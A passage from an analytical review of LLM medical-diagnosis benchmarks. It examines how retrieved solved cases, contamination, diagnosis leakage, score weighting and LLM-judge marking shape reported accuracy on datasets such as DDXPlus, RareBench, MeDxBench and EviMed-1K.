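An earlier experiment suggests that even a small collection of solved cases is enough. *StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models improve as they work through a series of tasks. The diagnosis task used 1,764 DDXPlus patients, 36 for each disease. GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) diagnosed 70.6% correctly without examples and 83.5% with 16 fixed examples. It reached 92.0% when the system retrieved up to 16 similar patients from those it had already diagnosed correctly. The collection started empty and never held more than 35 earlier patients with the same disease as the patient being diagnosed.

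Wu and colleagues also tried this on six other tasks, covering programming, database queries, software tool use and general questions. Retrieval added 21 points on DDXPlus but only 1 to 8 points on the others. Part of the difference may arise because DDXPlus has only 49 possible answers, which are easy to learn from a few labeled cases. The difference is also consistent with DDXPlus patients resembling one another much more than most real problems do.

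The 97% result still shows what a system could do with a large archive of confirmed cases, all recorded in identical wording by the same process that produced the new patient. A hospital might come close to having such an archive for influenza, but not for most of the diseases a doctor considers.

### Retrieved examples and rare diseases

RareBench patients are real, so the gain there can't be an artifact of generated data. But similar cases are easy to find, because the profiles describe the same abnormality in the same standard terms and because many patients share a disease. RAMEDIS, the largest public source in the subset, averages about ten patients per disease.

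Chen and colleagues had already found a similar effect when they introduced RareBench. They measured similarity in a different way, giving more weight to unusual findings. For each phenotype *t*, they calculated its information content:

information content of *t* = −log(*n* ÷ *N*)

Here *n* is the number of diseases with the phenotype or a more specific form of it, and *N* is the total number of diseases, 9,260. A phenotype found in five diseases counts about five times as much as one found in 2,000. This makes sense because two patients who both have a copper ring in the eye are much more likely to have the same disease than two who both have a poor appetite.

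Three retrieved cases raised top-1 accuracy by an average of 108% relative to its starting value across six models and all 2,185 patients in RareBench's open-ended task, compared with 23% for three random cases. On a smaller set of 75 hospital patients, retrieved cases raised the accuracy of Llama2-7B, a small 2023 model, from 21.3% to 66.7%. GPT-4 (the November 2023 version) scored 52.0% on the same patients without examples. But those 75 patients had only 16 different diseases among them, because the researchers deliberately included several patients with each disease.

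Retrieved examples can help greatly with a rare disease once someone has solved a similar case and recorded it in the same terms. This is useful for a specialist center with a registry, but a hospital seeing its first patient with a disease has no such case to retrieve. For many rare diseases, few cases exist anywhere.

iCRAFT-MD has only 140 skin cases covering a wide range of diseases, so the system can rarely draw on a solved case of the same disease. The vignettes are also free prose, so two clinicians might describe the same rash in different words. Rose and colleagues suggest that the extra cases acted as noise because each vignette is distinct.

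### Were the solved cases separate from the test patients?

If the solved cases included the test patients, each patient's nearest match would have been their own case, with the diagnosis attached. The paper doesn't describe where the solved cases came from or how the researchers kept them apart from the 100 test patients. They have published their code, which may show whether the two groups overlapped.

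The scores make the worst version of this error, in which the model sees the patient's own diagnosis, unlikely on two of the datasets. Such a model would get nearly every case right, but with retrieved examples, GPT-4o scored only 60% to 67% on iCRAFT-MD and 78% to 82% on RareBench, depending on the settings. On DDXPlus, a score of 97% could occur with or without the error. However, Wu and colleagues measured 92.0% using a design that never let a patient serve as their own example, so a high score doesn't require the error.

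Less obvious overlaps could still raise the RareBench score. A registry may include siblings with the same disease and nearly the same findings, or two reports of one patient. A stricter test would take the solved cases from one source and the test patients from another, for instance by retrieving cases from RAMEDIS to diagnose the patients in Beijing. This would show whether the method still works when a different hospital recorded the solved cases.

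### Do the models change places?

Llama3.1-70B and UltraMedical-70B are the same size, but only UltraMedical has extra medical training. The table gives their scores when given the full profile but no solved cases or step-by-step instructions.

| | DDXPlus | iCRAFT-MD | RareBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraMedical-70B, top-1 | 58% | 31% | 44% |
| Llama3.1-70B, top-1 | 54% | 40% | 39% |
| UltraMedical-70B, top-5 | 70% | 39% | 70% |
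| Llama3.1-70B, top-5 | 78% | 64% | 77% |

A researcher comparing top-1 accuracy would choose UltraMedical after testing only on DDXPlus or RareBench, but Llama after testing only on iCRAFT-MD. However, the gaps of 4, 9 and 5 points are all smaller than their margins of error, which are about 13 or 14 points.

Both models saw the same patients, so results for each case could narrow that margin, but not by enough. Even if the 5-point gap on RareBench came from just five patients whom UltraMedical got right and Llama got wrong, and they agreed on the rest, two equally good models that disagreed on five patients would produce a split that lopsided, in one direction or the other, one time in 16. The 9-point gap on iCRAFT-MD would be convincing only if the models disagreed on no more than about 17 patients, but they would disagree on about 46 if their errors were unrelated.

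Llama is ahead on all three datasets by top-5 accuracy, so the reversal disappears. Only its 25-point lead on iCRAFT-MD is clearly larger than sampling error. Rose and colleagues conclude that medically trained models do worse than general ones of similar size, and suggest that narrow training makes them worse at following instructions. The skin result supports this conclusion, but the evidence from the other two datasets is weak. If narrow training does have this effect, part of UltraMedical's low score reflects trouble with a 394-item list rather than poor knowledge of skin disease.

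In one of the paper's tests, the models could ask only five questions and had no search results or solved cases. GPT-4o got 40% right on iCRAFT-MD and UltraMedical-70B got 23%, but on RareBench UltraMedical got 40% and GPT-4o got 11%. This reversal is too large to be chance. The two models were about equal when given the full RareBench profiles, so the difference seems to come from the conversation.

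One possible cause is the simulated patient. The paper doesn't specify whether each model also played its own patient. If so, a model that revealed more of the record when playing the patient would have made its own diagnostic task easier.

### Starting with little information

Before the main interactive test, the researchers used the full-profile results to choose a diagnosis method for each dataset. They chose retrieved examples for DDXPlus and RareBench, and step-by-step reasoning without examples for iCRAFT-MD. They then gave the system only the starting information. The table shows GPT-4o's top-1 accuracy on 100 patients per dataset.

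| Information and method | DDXPlus | iCRAFT-MD | RareBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting information only | 27% | 18% | 11% |
| 15 questions, no search or solved cases | 69% | 46% | 36% |
| MEDDxAgent, one round (5 questions) | 74% | 52% | 51% |
| MEDDxAgent, two rounds (10 questions) | 78% | 54% | 56% |
| MEDDxAgent, three rounds (15 questions) | 86% | 54% | 50% |
| Full profile, best diagnosis method | 97% | 68% | 82% |

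After three rounds, the 95% confidence intervals are about 79% to 93% on DDXPlus, 44% to 64% on iCRAFT-MD and 40% to 60% on RareBench. The system clearly did best on DDXPlus, but the test can't show whether the skin cases or the rare diseases were harder. The changes on RareBench over the three rounds (51%, 56%, 50%) are also within sampling error. The paper says the best number of rounds depends on the dataset and the model, but most of this variation could be chance.

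Rose and colleagues report that MEDDxAgent improved accuracy by more than 10 points. The fairest comparison is with the same model asking the same number of questions without the rest of the system. These are the changes in top-1 accuracy, in percentage points, after 15 questions.

| Model | DDXPlus | iCRAFT-MD | RareBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +17 | +8 | +14 |
| Llama3.1-70B | +12 | +6 | +17 |
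| Llama3.1-8B | +18 | +1 | −4 |

The gain exceeds 10 points in five of the nine comparisons, none of them on iCRAFT-MD, where the system had no solved cases to draw on. Much of MEDDxAgent's advantage therefore probably comes from retrieving solved cases. On DDXPlus, for example, GPT-4o scored 72% after five questions with retrieved cases alone, and 74% when the system also searched the medical literature.

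The researchers also point out that MEDDxAgent scored higher on DDXPlus after 15 questions (86%) than GPT-4o did with the full profile (69%). But GPT-4o was not given solved cases when it scored 69%. With them, it scored 97% on full profiles, so having to ask for the information lowered the score by 11 points on DDXPlus. The same comparison gives a drop of 14 points on iCRAFT-MD and 32 on RareBench.

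The settings create two further problems. The paper describes one sample of 100 patients per dataset, so the researchers apparently chose each method on the same patients they used for the final scores. This probably matters little on DDXPlus and RareBench, where retrieved examples gave the best results by a wide margin. The bigger problem is that the system needs different settings for each dataset. When a patient has a rash, a clinic can't tell before diagnosis whether a rare disease is causing it, so it wouldn't know whether to use the skin or rare-disease settings.

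### Right answers without a patient

The system has no information about RareBench patients before the first question. GPT-4o still put the right disease first for 11 of the 100 patients, and Llama3.1-70B did so for 20. Choosing at random from the 102 diseases would be right for about one of them.

Llama ranked the right disease first for 20 of the 100 patients. Its average rank was 6.81, with each miss counted as 11. Any other correct diagnosis in its top ten ranked second or lower, so the model must have included the right disease in its top ten for at least 45 patients.

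The most likely explanation is that a few diseases make up a large share of the test patients, and that the solved cases revealed which ones. With nothing to match on, the system may have retrieved the same five cases each time, and the model could then have named the same common diseases for everyone. This would not help in a hospital with a different case mix. Some of the 82% that GPT-4o reached with full profiles may also come from the solved cases revealing which diseases are common in the collection.

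The missing starting information also makes the interactive test harder on RareBench than on the other datasets. A doctor who knows that a 61-year-old man has had lesions for seven months can ask about the lesions, but on RareBench the model must spend its first questions finding out which part of the body is affected. With questions alone, GPT-4o scored 11% after 5 questions, 24% after 10 and 36% after 15, so it was still improving quickly when it reached the limit.

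### Fixed and flexible rounds

The researchers also let the coordinator choose each next step instead of following a fixed order, so it could, for example, return to the patient after a search. After three rounds, GPT-4o did slightly worse this way on all three datasets: 81% against 86% on DDXPlus, 52% against 54% on iCRAFT-MD and 46% against 50% on RareBench. The fixed order was also 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast. The Llama models often kept questioning the patient when they could have searched or updated the diagnosis.

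The paper says the fixed order was consistently better, but there are exceptions. On RareBench, for example, Llama3.1-8B got 18% right after three flexible rounds and 7% after three fixed ones.

### The progress measure

Top-1 accuracy doesn't record whether the right disease is moving up the list, so Rose and colleagues introduced a measure of average progress. For each patient, it takes the drop in the correct disease's rank from one round to the next and averages it:

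progress = [(*r*₁ − *r*₂) + (*r*₂ − *r*₃) + …] ÷ (number of rounds − 1)

Suppose the right disease is ranked eighth after the first round, third after the second and first after the third. It rises five places and then two, so the patient's progress is (5 + 2) ÷ 2 = 3.5. Progress is then averaged over all patients.

The middle ranks cancel out, so the formula reduces to the first rank minus the last, divided by the number of steps. If a patient's disease goes from eighth place to missing (rank 11), then to first place, the score is also (−3 + 10) ÷ 2 = 3.5. The measure therefore can't distinguish steady improvement from a list that got worse before it got better.

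The progress score also favors systems that start badly, because a system that is right from the first round has no room to improve and scores 0. On DDXPlus, Llama3.1-8B scored 1.73 for progress over two rounds and GPT-4o scored 0.32, but at the end GPT-4o was right for 78% of patients and Llama3.1-8B for 56%.

The average ranks need some caution. Under the paper's stated rule, a missing disease counts as rank 11, so no average can exceed 11, but its tables give averages of 15.30 and 16.25 for UltraMedical3.1-8B on DDXPlus. Some runs must have used a different rule. Also, for three models, the DDXPlus scores labeled as the baseline without a search are identical to the scores another table gives for five fixed examples. The top-k figures seem more reliable, and none of these errors is large enough to explain the main results.

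### Disease or test design?

Rose and colleagues write that they assembled their benchmark to measure performance at different levels of rarity, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

| | DDXPlus | iCRAFT-MD | RareBench subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases | Causes of cough, sore throat or breathing trouble | Skin diseases | Rare diseases, many of them metabolic |
| Patients | Simulated | Written by question writers and clinicians | Real |
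| Profile | Fixed first-person sentences | Clinician's prose | Standard terms |
| Candidate list | 49 | 394 | 102 |
| Known at the start | Age, sex, main complaint | Age, sex, main complaint | Nothing |
| Other cases of the same disease | Thousands | Few or none | About ten in the largest public source |

Three datasets are too few to separate the effects of six differences. Even if each difference added or subtracted a fixed number of points, three scores would be enough to estimate the effects of only two. GPT-4o scores 86% on DDXPlus and 50% on RareBench after three rounds, and any of the differences in the table could account for part of that gap.

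Comparisons within one dataset show how large these other effects can be. When Li and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B on the full records of the 140 iCRAFT-MD cases, it chose the right answer from four options 82% of the time. The closely related Llama3.1-70B scored 40% on 100 of the same cases with 394 options. The diseases were the same, so most of the 42-point drop probably comes from the longer list. By comparison, GPT-4o's scores on the three datasets differed by at most 24 points when it was given full profiles and no solved cases.

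How a test is run can matter just as much. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) scored 91.6% on DDXPlus in a different interactive test, with about 500 patients judging by the published confidence interval. In the tests by Rose and colleagues, a slightly later GPT-4o scored 69% on DDXPlus, both after 15 questions and with the full profile. Both tests drew on the same simulated patients and diseases, so the gap of more than 20 points must come mostly from how the system collected information, what information it was given or how the researchers marked its answers.

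The authors acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't cover all specialties or match the mix of patients doctors see. They also note that the cases are in English and contain only text, that they tested few models, and that the system is slow and expensive to run. They warn that doctors would need training to avoid relying on it too much. In their review of errors on RareBench, the system often relied too heavily on the solved cases and ranked more common conditions above rarer ones. This would be expected if common diseases supply most of the examples.

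Researchers could separate the effects by changing one thing at a time within a dataset. They could hide the age, sex and main complaint of the DDXPlus patients to see how much performance drops when a system starts without them. They could cut the RareBench list to 49 diseases, or rewrite its profiles as vignettes. To measure the effect of rarity itself, they could build on task 3 of RareBench, which draws its common and rare diseases from one hospital, and add a similar number of solved cases for each disease.

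## Larger benchmarks pooled from many sources

With 100 patients per dataset, Rose and colleagues could not distinguish the performance of most of their models. Several research groups have since built larger tests by pooling cases from existing collections. A larger pool reduces sampling error, but the sources still differ in their patients, flaws and answer keys, and an overall average hides those differences.

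*MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026) introduces MeDxBench, an interactive test with 4,421 cases from five public sources and 20 specialties. It has more than twice as many cases as any other interactive test in the paper's comparison.

### How MeDxBench chose its cases

| Source | Kind of case | Available | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT-MD | Vignettes from a website and from clinicians | 200 | 200 |
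| DiagnosisArena | Case reports from journals such as *JAMA* | 915 | 897 |
| MedMCQA | Questions from Indian medical entrance exams | 194,000 | 847 |
| MedQA | Questions in the style of US licensing exams | 12,000 | 1,489 |
| PubMed | Published case reports that physicians selected | 988 | 988 |

The researchers kept only cases that describe a patient and have an established diagnosis. They dropped questions about treatment or general medical knowledge, descriptions of 200 characters or fewer, and cases that could be solved only with an image. About one in 230 MedMCQA questions remained. They also removed cases that appeared in more than one source. Overlap is a risk in pooled benchmarks because some collections include cases from others. For example, most of the full CRAFT-MD set is US licensing questions, and Sanghvi and colleagues appear to have used only the other 200 cases.

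The answer key contains 4,113 different disease labels. Of these, 655 are common (more than 1 person in 100 worldwide), 1,098 are uncommon, and 2,360 are rare by the European threshold of 1 in 2,000. It covers far more diseases than RareBench, which has 421, but averages about one case per disease, too few to measure accuracy on any particular one.

### The simulated patient and the marking rule

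To prevent diagnosis leakage, Sanghvi and colleagues set out to delete every explicit mention of the correct diagnosis from the case descriptions. They checked by hand that the deletions had not removed useful clinical evidence.

GPT-4o plays the patient. It sees the case description but not the answer key, and it must say "I don't know" if the description doesn't cover a question. The system under test opens with "What brings you in today?" and has 20 turns. After each turn, it names three possible diagnoses and rates its confidence in each. The conversation ends early if its confidence in one of them reaches 95%.

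A language model checked 84,739 of the simulated patient's answers and rated 97.2% accurate. Most of the errors were omissions, and the patient made up clinical details in 457 answers. The larger problem is that it answered "I don't know" in 58% of turns. In the published example, a man with abdominal pain and jaundice doesn't know whether he has had nausea, vomiting or a fever. MEDDxAgent's simulated patient had the same weakness.

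In MeDxBench, GPT-4o also grades the final diagnosis, accepting synonyms and answers more specific than the answer key but rejecting more general ones. CRAFT-MD has the opposite rule, so the answer "lymphoma" for a patient with Hodgkin's lymphoma is correct under CRAFT-MD but wrong under MeDxBench, even though MeDxBench includes CRAFT-MD cases.

### Scores by source

In the baseline, one model asks the questions and proposes diagnoses. MeDxAgent adds a model that summarizes the conversation, ten models that play a general physician and nine specialists, a search of a database linking symptoms to diseases, and a model that lists the missing evidence. From the tenth turn, it also asks questions chosen to distinguish between its leading diagnoses. In a simpler version of the system, average accuracy was 52.8% when those questions started at the tenth turn and 34.7% when they started at the second.

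The table gives top-1 accuracy for GPT-4o (the November 2024 version). In the last column, it received the whole case at once.

| Source | Cases | Baseline | MeDxAgent | Full case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT-MD | 200 | 52.5% | 66.5% | 65.5% |
| DiagnosisArena | 897 | 18.8% | 27.4% | 31.7% |
| MedMCQA | 847 | 57.3% | 69.8% | 76.3% |
| MedQA | 1,489 | 45.9% | 56.9% | 68.6% |
| PubMed | 988 | 60.9% | 66.6% | 92.0% |
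| Mean of the five sources | | 47.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |

When given all the facts, the same model, graded by the same judge, scored from 31.7% to 92.0% across sources. A score on one source is therefore a poor guide to scores on the others. Sampling error cannot explain the range, since even the smallest source has a margin of error of only about 7 points.

Test conditions also affect accuracy. Sanghvi and colleagues ran MeDxAgent on the PubMed cases a second time, using the rules of VivaBench, the benchmark the cases came from. GPT-4o's accuracy was 43.3% under those rules and 66.6% under the researchers' own.

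### What the average hides

The headline figure of 57.4% is a plain mean in which each source counts for a fifth. One CRAFT-MD case therefore has as much influence as seven MedQA cases. If every case counts equally, the figure is 56.0%. The difference is small here, but it is larger for another of the paper's claims, that MeDxAgent closes 52.3% of the gap between the baseline and the full case:

(57.4 − 47.1) ÷ (66.8 − 47.1) = 52.3%

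With every case weighted equally, MeDxAgent's accuracy is 56.0%, compared with 46.2% for the baseline and 67.7% for GPT-4o given the full case, so MeDxAgent closes about 45% of the gap. That share ranges from 18% on PubMed to slightly over 100% on CRAFT-MD, where MeDxAgent diagnosed two more patients correctly than GPT-4o did with the full case.

Neither weighting reflects how often doctors see each kind of patient. The number of cases from each source depends on how many passed the filters.

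The average also hides a reversal. Sanghvi and colleagues ran the same system with two other models, Grok-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, without adjusting it.

| Source | Grok-4.1, baseline | Grok-4.1, MeDxAgent | DeepSeek-V3.2, baseline | DeepSeek-V3.2, MeDxAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT-MD | 53.5% | 62.0% | 56.0% | 65.0% |
| DiagnosisArena | 26.6% | 28.8% | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| MedMCQA | 60.7% | 63.8% | 61.6% | 66.6% |
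| MedQA | 47.4% | 51.4% | 48.2% | 54.3% |
| PubMed | 69.4% | 63.8% | 65.8% | 60.5% |

Mean accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points for both models, and the researchers conclude that the design works across model families. But on the PubMed cases, the system lowered accuracy by 5.6 points for Grok-4.1 and 5.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Both drops exceed the margin of error of about 4 points for a comparison on 988 cases. Weighting every case equally reduces the overall gains to 1.5 and 2.2 points, respectively.

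The gain for GPT-4o was 10.3 points, several times larger. Sanghvi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had more room to improve. Another possible reason is that they developed the system with GPT-4o, comparing 15 versions on these same cases and building each stage on the best version so far. Chance can't explain much of a 10-point gain on 4,421 cases, but the design may suit GPT-4o's particular tendencies.

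MeDxAgent with GPT-4o correctly diagnosed 61.1% of patients with common diseases, 64.5% with uncommon ones and 49.0% with rare ones, compared with 56.3%, 55.4% and 37.1% for the baseline. The improvement was largest for rare diseases. These figures don't isolate the effect of rarity, because the rare diseases probably come far more often from journal case reports than from exam questions, and the two sources differ in length, style and difficulty.

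### Why 92% on published case reports is suspicious

With the full case, GPT-4o scored 92.0% on the PubMed cases, Grok-4.1 92.6% and DeepSeek-V3.2 91.5%. The same models scored between 62% and 69% on MedQA, although the PubMed cases are published reports, many of unusual patients, and should not be easier than exam questions. Sanghvi and colleagues suggest contamination, since the models' training data could easily include these reports.

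Contamination can't fully explain the score, because the three models scored only 32% to 36% on DiagnosisArena, which also consists of published case reports. The PubMed reports may be easier to find online in full, but two features of that dataset could also raise the score.

The diagnosis can leak into the description that the patient model works from. The answer key for the man with jaundice, one of the PubMed cases, names two conditions related to the antibody IgG4, a false tumor in the liver and an inflammation of the pancreas. His description still includes "type I autoimmune pancreatitis" and "IgG4-associated hepatic IPT" (inflammatory pseudotumor). The deletion step may have missed these terms because the answer key uses slightly different wording. When the system asks about his medical history at the sixth turn, the patient names both conditions. The system still doesn't rank the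 false tumor first until the seventeenth turn, and the judge marks its final answer correct. One printed example isn't enough to tell how common such leaks are. Leakage could also explain why GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 66.6% in conversation, because a model that reads the whole description would see every leak, while a model in conversation would see only those its questions brought out.

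The only MeDxBench cases with more than one accepted answer come from PubMed. These 546 cases make up 55% of the PubMed total, and the judge gives full marks for matching any of the accepted answers.

Researchers could test for leakage by searching the 988 descriptions for synonyms and abbreviations of the diagnosis, then separately scoring the cases that contain none. If their score stayed near 92%, contamination would become the more likely cause.

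### Cases newer than the training data

Contamination is harder to check directly because most developers don't publish their training data. *Test of Time* (2025) describes two common indirect tests. Researchers can reword the questions and see whether the score drops, or they can compare scores on questions released before and after the model's training cutoff. Rewording is the weaker test for medical cases, because a rare combination of findings identifies a report however it is phrased.

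*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes a careful version of the second test, using case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers run each model 20 times on each case and record how often the right disease appears anywhere in its list. They compare the results for cases published before the model's cutoff with those for cases published after it.

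The broadest result comes from *LiveMedBench* (2026), which continually adds new cases. It tested 38 language models, and they did consistently worse on cases from after their training cutoffs. This is good evidence that contamination raises medical scores in general, although newer cases could also be harder, for example because they involve treatments or infections that a model has never read about.

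*First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested how severe contamination affects scores. The researchers published 30% of their consultation cases and kept 70% private, then deliberately contaminated two systems with the published cases. They gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the cases and their expert answers in its prompt, and they trained a small medical model on the cases. Both systems were nearly perfect on the published cases and clearly worse on the private ones. A near-perfect score on public cases is therefore a warning sign of contamination, but only a comparison with private or newer cases can confirm the cause.

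Some benchmarks avoid the problem by replacing their cases. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,407 recent case reports and refreshes the set twice a year. The best of 26 models reached a case accuracy of 35.7%, and senior physicians did better than most of them. The 35.7% isn't comparable with the 92% on MeDxBench's PubMed cases, because LiveClin includes images and has nearly five questions per case, covering care well beyond the diagnosis.

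### EviMed-1K: equal numbers from five sources

EviMed-1K, from *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Long, Bao and Wei, 2026), avoids MeDxBench's weighting problem by taking 200 cases from each of five sources: exam cases, skin cases, journal reports, rare diseases and real hospital records. A language model split each case into single facts. A simulated patient holds the symptoms and history, and a separate "reporter" holds the examination and test results, so the doctor model, which has 16 turns, has to decide whom to ask. Long and colleagues also measure coverage, the share of a case's facts that the model uncovers.

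The table shows GPT-5's top-1 accuracy when given the full case and when working through conversation. For Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, it shows only full-case accuracy.

| Source (200 cases each) | GPT-5, full case | GPT-5, conversation | Qwen2.5-72B, full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam cases (AgentClinic-MedQA) | 97.5% | 78.0% | 75.5% |
| Skin cases (CRAFT-MD) | 93.5% | 75.0% | 59.0% |
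| Journal reports (DiagnosisArena) | 75.0% | 47.0% | 24.5% |
| Rare diseases (RareArena) | 75.0% | 37.0% | 32.0% |
| Hospital records (ClinicalBench) | 64.0% | 47.0% | 64.5% |

GPT-5's score fell the most in conversation on the rare diseases, where it halved. On the hospital records, GPT-5 did no better than the much older Qwen model when given the full record, although it led by 50 points on the journal reports. The hospital records may contain errors or diagnoses that the text doesn't support, which would limit every model's score. A hospital that compared the two models only on these records would see no reason to prefer GPT-5.

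Long and colleagues found that models that reason well don't always ask good questions. Given full rare-disease cases, GPT-5-mini scored 68.0% and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 61.5%. In conversation, GPT-5-mini scored only 15.5% to DeepSeek-V3.2's 24.5%, and it uncovered fewer of the facts. In another experiment, the small Qwen2.5-7B asked the questions and GPT-5-mini made the diagnosis. The pair averaged 58.2% across the five sources, compared with 51.5% when GPT-5-mini did both under the same procedure.

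MeDxBench and EviMed-1K share several sources, so they aren't independent checks on each other, yet their results can differ sharply. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 36.2% on MeDxBench's 897 DiagnosisArena cases and 56.5% on EviMed-1K's 200, with the full case provided both times. The 20-point gap is far larger than sampling error would explain. Long and colleagues told the model to reason before answering, which may explain part of the gap, and the choice of cases and the marking may explain more.

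### CLIMB: patients with several diseases

All the scores so far measure whether a model names one correct disease per patient, or any one of several. Kesmen and colleagues designed CLIMB to test whether a model can identify all of a patient's diseases. Besides the 800 patients merged from DDXPlus records, it has 800 child patients generated from ePOCT+, a set of decision rules that clinicians wrote for treating sick children.

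The generator picks the first disease according to how common it is, and favors additional diseases that tend to occur with it. For ePOCT+, those tendencies come from real children's confirmed diagnoses. DDXPlus patients have only one disease each, so a language model estimated the tendencies instead. Clinicians checked a list of impossible disease pairs. The generator then merges the findings and starts again if they conflict.

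The table gives the share of DDXPlus patients for whom a model named exactly the right set of diseases. Each row covers 200 patients, and the models are from 2026.

| Diseases per patient | GPT-5.6, full record | GPT-5.6, conversation | Gemini 3.8 Flash, full record | Gemini 3.8 Flash, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 76% | 22% |
| 2 | 10% | 6% | 23% | 8% |
| 3 | 4% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
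| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In conversation, none of the six models got more than 10% of the sets exactly right on either source, averaged over all four groups. Exact matching gives no credit for a partly correct set, so Kesmen and colleagues also use the Jaccard score, the number of diseases in both the answer and the key divided by the number in either. If a patient has two diseases and the model names three, one of them correct, the score is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. The best average score in conversation was 0.32 on DDXPlus and 0.39 on ePOCT+.

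To find out how models miss the second disease, the researchers created patients with two equally severe diseases and started the conversation with symptoms of one. GPT-5.6 found that disease about twice as often as the other. In a second experiment, they changed the next two symptoms so that either disease could cause them. GPT-5.6 then found the second disease in 51% of patients, up from 37%, but named both in only 32%, up from 27%. Making it keep asking questions, up to 20, didn't help because it mostly added wrong diagnoses.

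Top-1 accuracy would miss this failure because it gives full credit to a model that names only one of a patient's four diseases, even though a patient with pneumonia and anemia, for example, needs treatment for both. A correct guess is also easier when the patient has more diseases.

### One common disease against one rare disease

In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and Guo (2026) used one source and one format for both common and rare cases, which none of the pooled benchmarks does. From a Chinese database of peer-reviewed cases, they took 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare autoimmune disease that attacks cartilage. The four models received the history first and gave three possible diagnoses, then received the examination and test results and gave a final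 diagnosis. Two researchers marked the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

The table gives the number of correct diagnoses out of 28.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K1.5 | Doubao 1.5 | Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPD, first choice from the history | 25 | 25 | 23 | 25 |
| COPD, final diagnosis | 26 | 26 | 25 | 23 |
| Polychondritis, first choice from the history | 9 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
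| Polychondritis, final diagnosis | 20 | 7 | 22 | 8 |

The four models looked almost the same on COPD but very different on polychondritis. The gap between the diseases also depended on the model and the stage. For Doubao, it shrank from 13 patients to 3 once the test results were available, and 3 patients could be chance. For Kimi, it was still 19 patients after the results. A single figure for how much worse language models do on rare diseases would describe none of these models well.

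The most common error on polychondritis was ignoring findings that ruled a disease out, which accounted for 21 of the 61 errors. RareBench's phenotype lists leave out such findings, so they can't be used to test for this error.

Two diseases are too few to say much about rare diseases in general. Wang and colleagues chose polychondritis partly because it affects many organs, so the results may reflect its complexity more than its rarity. They also left out patients with other serious illnesses, which probably raised the scores. They reworded the cases into everyday language, partly to reduce contamination, but acknowledged that a model might still recognize them.

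### One answer, marked three ways

Benchmark designers can score an answer by exact match, by having a language model judge it, or by giving partial credit for near misses. Exact matching gives the same result every time, but it needs a candidate list so that the system uses the same disease names as the answer key.

*H-DDx* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) developed a partial-credit method and tested 22 language models on 730 DDXPlus patients, asking for five diagnoses per patient without a candidate list. One patient, a 21-year-old woman who works in daycare, has a fever, sore throat, cough and blocked nose. The correct diagnosis is an upper respiratory infection. Gemma3-4B, a small open model, answered viral meningitis, sinusitis, acute pharyngitis (a sore throat), COVID-19 and cellulitis (a skin infection).

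- **Exact match:** wrong, because "upper respiratory infection" isn't on the list.
- **A language model as judge:** right. GPT-4o decided that acute pharyngitis was the same disease.
- **H-DDx:** 0.19 out of 1. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.77 for the same patient with a list of five respiratory infections that included the right one.

The judge's decision is debatable. A sore throat is one kind of upper respiratory infection, but DDXPlus treats viral sore throat as a separate disease, so a system that had to choose from the dataset's 49 disease names would have been marked wrong for the same answer.

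### How far to trust a language model as judge

Many scores in this field depend on such judges, and studies of their reliability conflict. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, three senior physicians from a panel of 12 marked each answer. The judge agreed with their consensus on every diagnosis, while individual physicians agreed with that consensus 92.67% of the time. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports that a jury of language models matched an expert panel's scores more closely than a second human panel did, although the second panel scored only 30 cases.

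*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which language-model judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), the best judge agreed with physicians at least as well as physicians agreed with each other on some sets of cases, but no unmodified model did so on all five. GPT-5 graded one set of diagnostic cases 15 points lower than physicians did. Gemini matched the physicians' average on that set but was too strict on another.

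Fang and colleagues had two resident physicians recheck 70 answers. The physicians chose the same diagnosis as the judge 80.7% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (84.6%). But the judge mostly erred by accepting wrong answers and rarely rejected a valid one. Such errors raise every score, especially for models that give vague answers.

### How H-DDx gives partial credit

H-DDx uses ICD-10, the international coding system for diseases, which has four levels. Influenza, for example, belongs to the section "influenza and pneumonia", which belongs to the chapter on respiratory diseases. (Studies of rare diseases often use other disease catalogues for marking, which the next section covers.)

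The method first turns each free-text diagnosis into a code. A search finds 15 candidate codes and GPT-4o picks one, so a language model still plays a part. Its choice matched the clinicians' code for 93.1% of 101 test diagnoses. The method then adds every higher level to both the system's list and the reference list, and counts the entries that they share:

precision = shared entries ÷ entries in the system's expanded list

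recall = shared entries ÷ entries in the expanded reference list

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For a whole test, Lim and colleagues average precision and recall over all patients before combining them.

In one example of the method, the patient is a 48-year-old woman with cystic fibrosis and bronchiectasis, a lasting widening of the airways. GPT-4o named bronchiectasis. MediPhi, a small model with extra medical training, missed it and listed pneumonia, bronchitis, tuberculosis, a clot in the lung and lung cancer. The reference list has five diseases, which expand to 13 entries.

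| | GPT-4o | MediPhi |
|---|---|---|
| Right disease in the top five | Yes | No |
| Entries after expansion | 16 | 15 |
| Entries shared with the reference list | 3 | 8 |
| Precision | 3/16 = 0.19 | 8/15 = 0.53 |
| Recall | 3/13 = 0.23 | 8/13 = 0.62 |
| H-DDx score | 0.21 | 0.57 |

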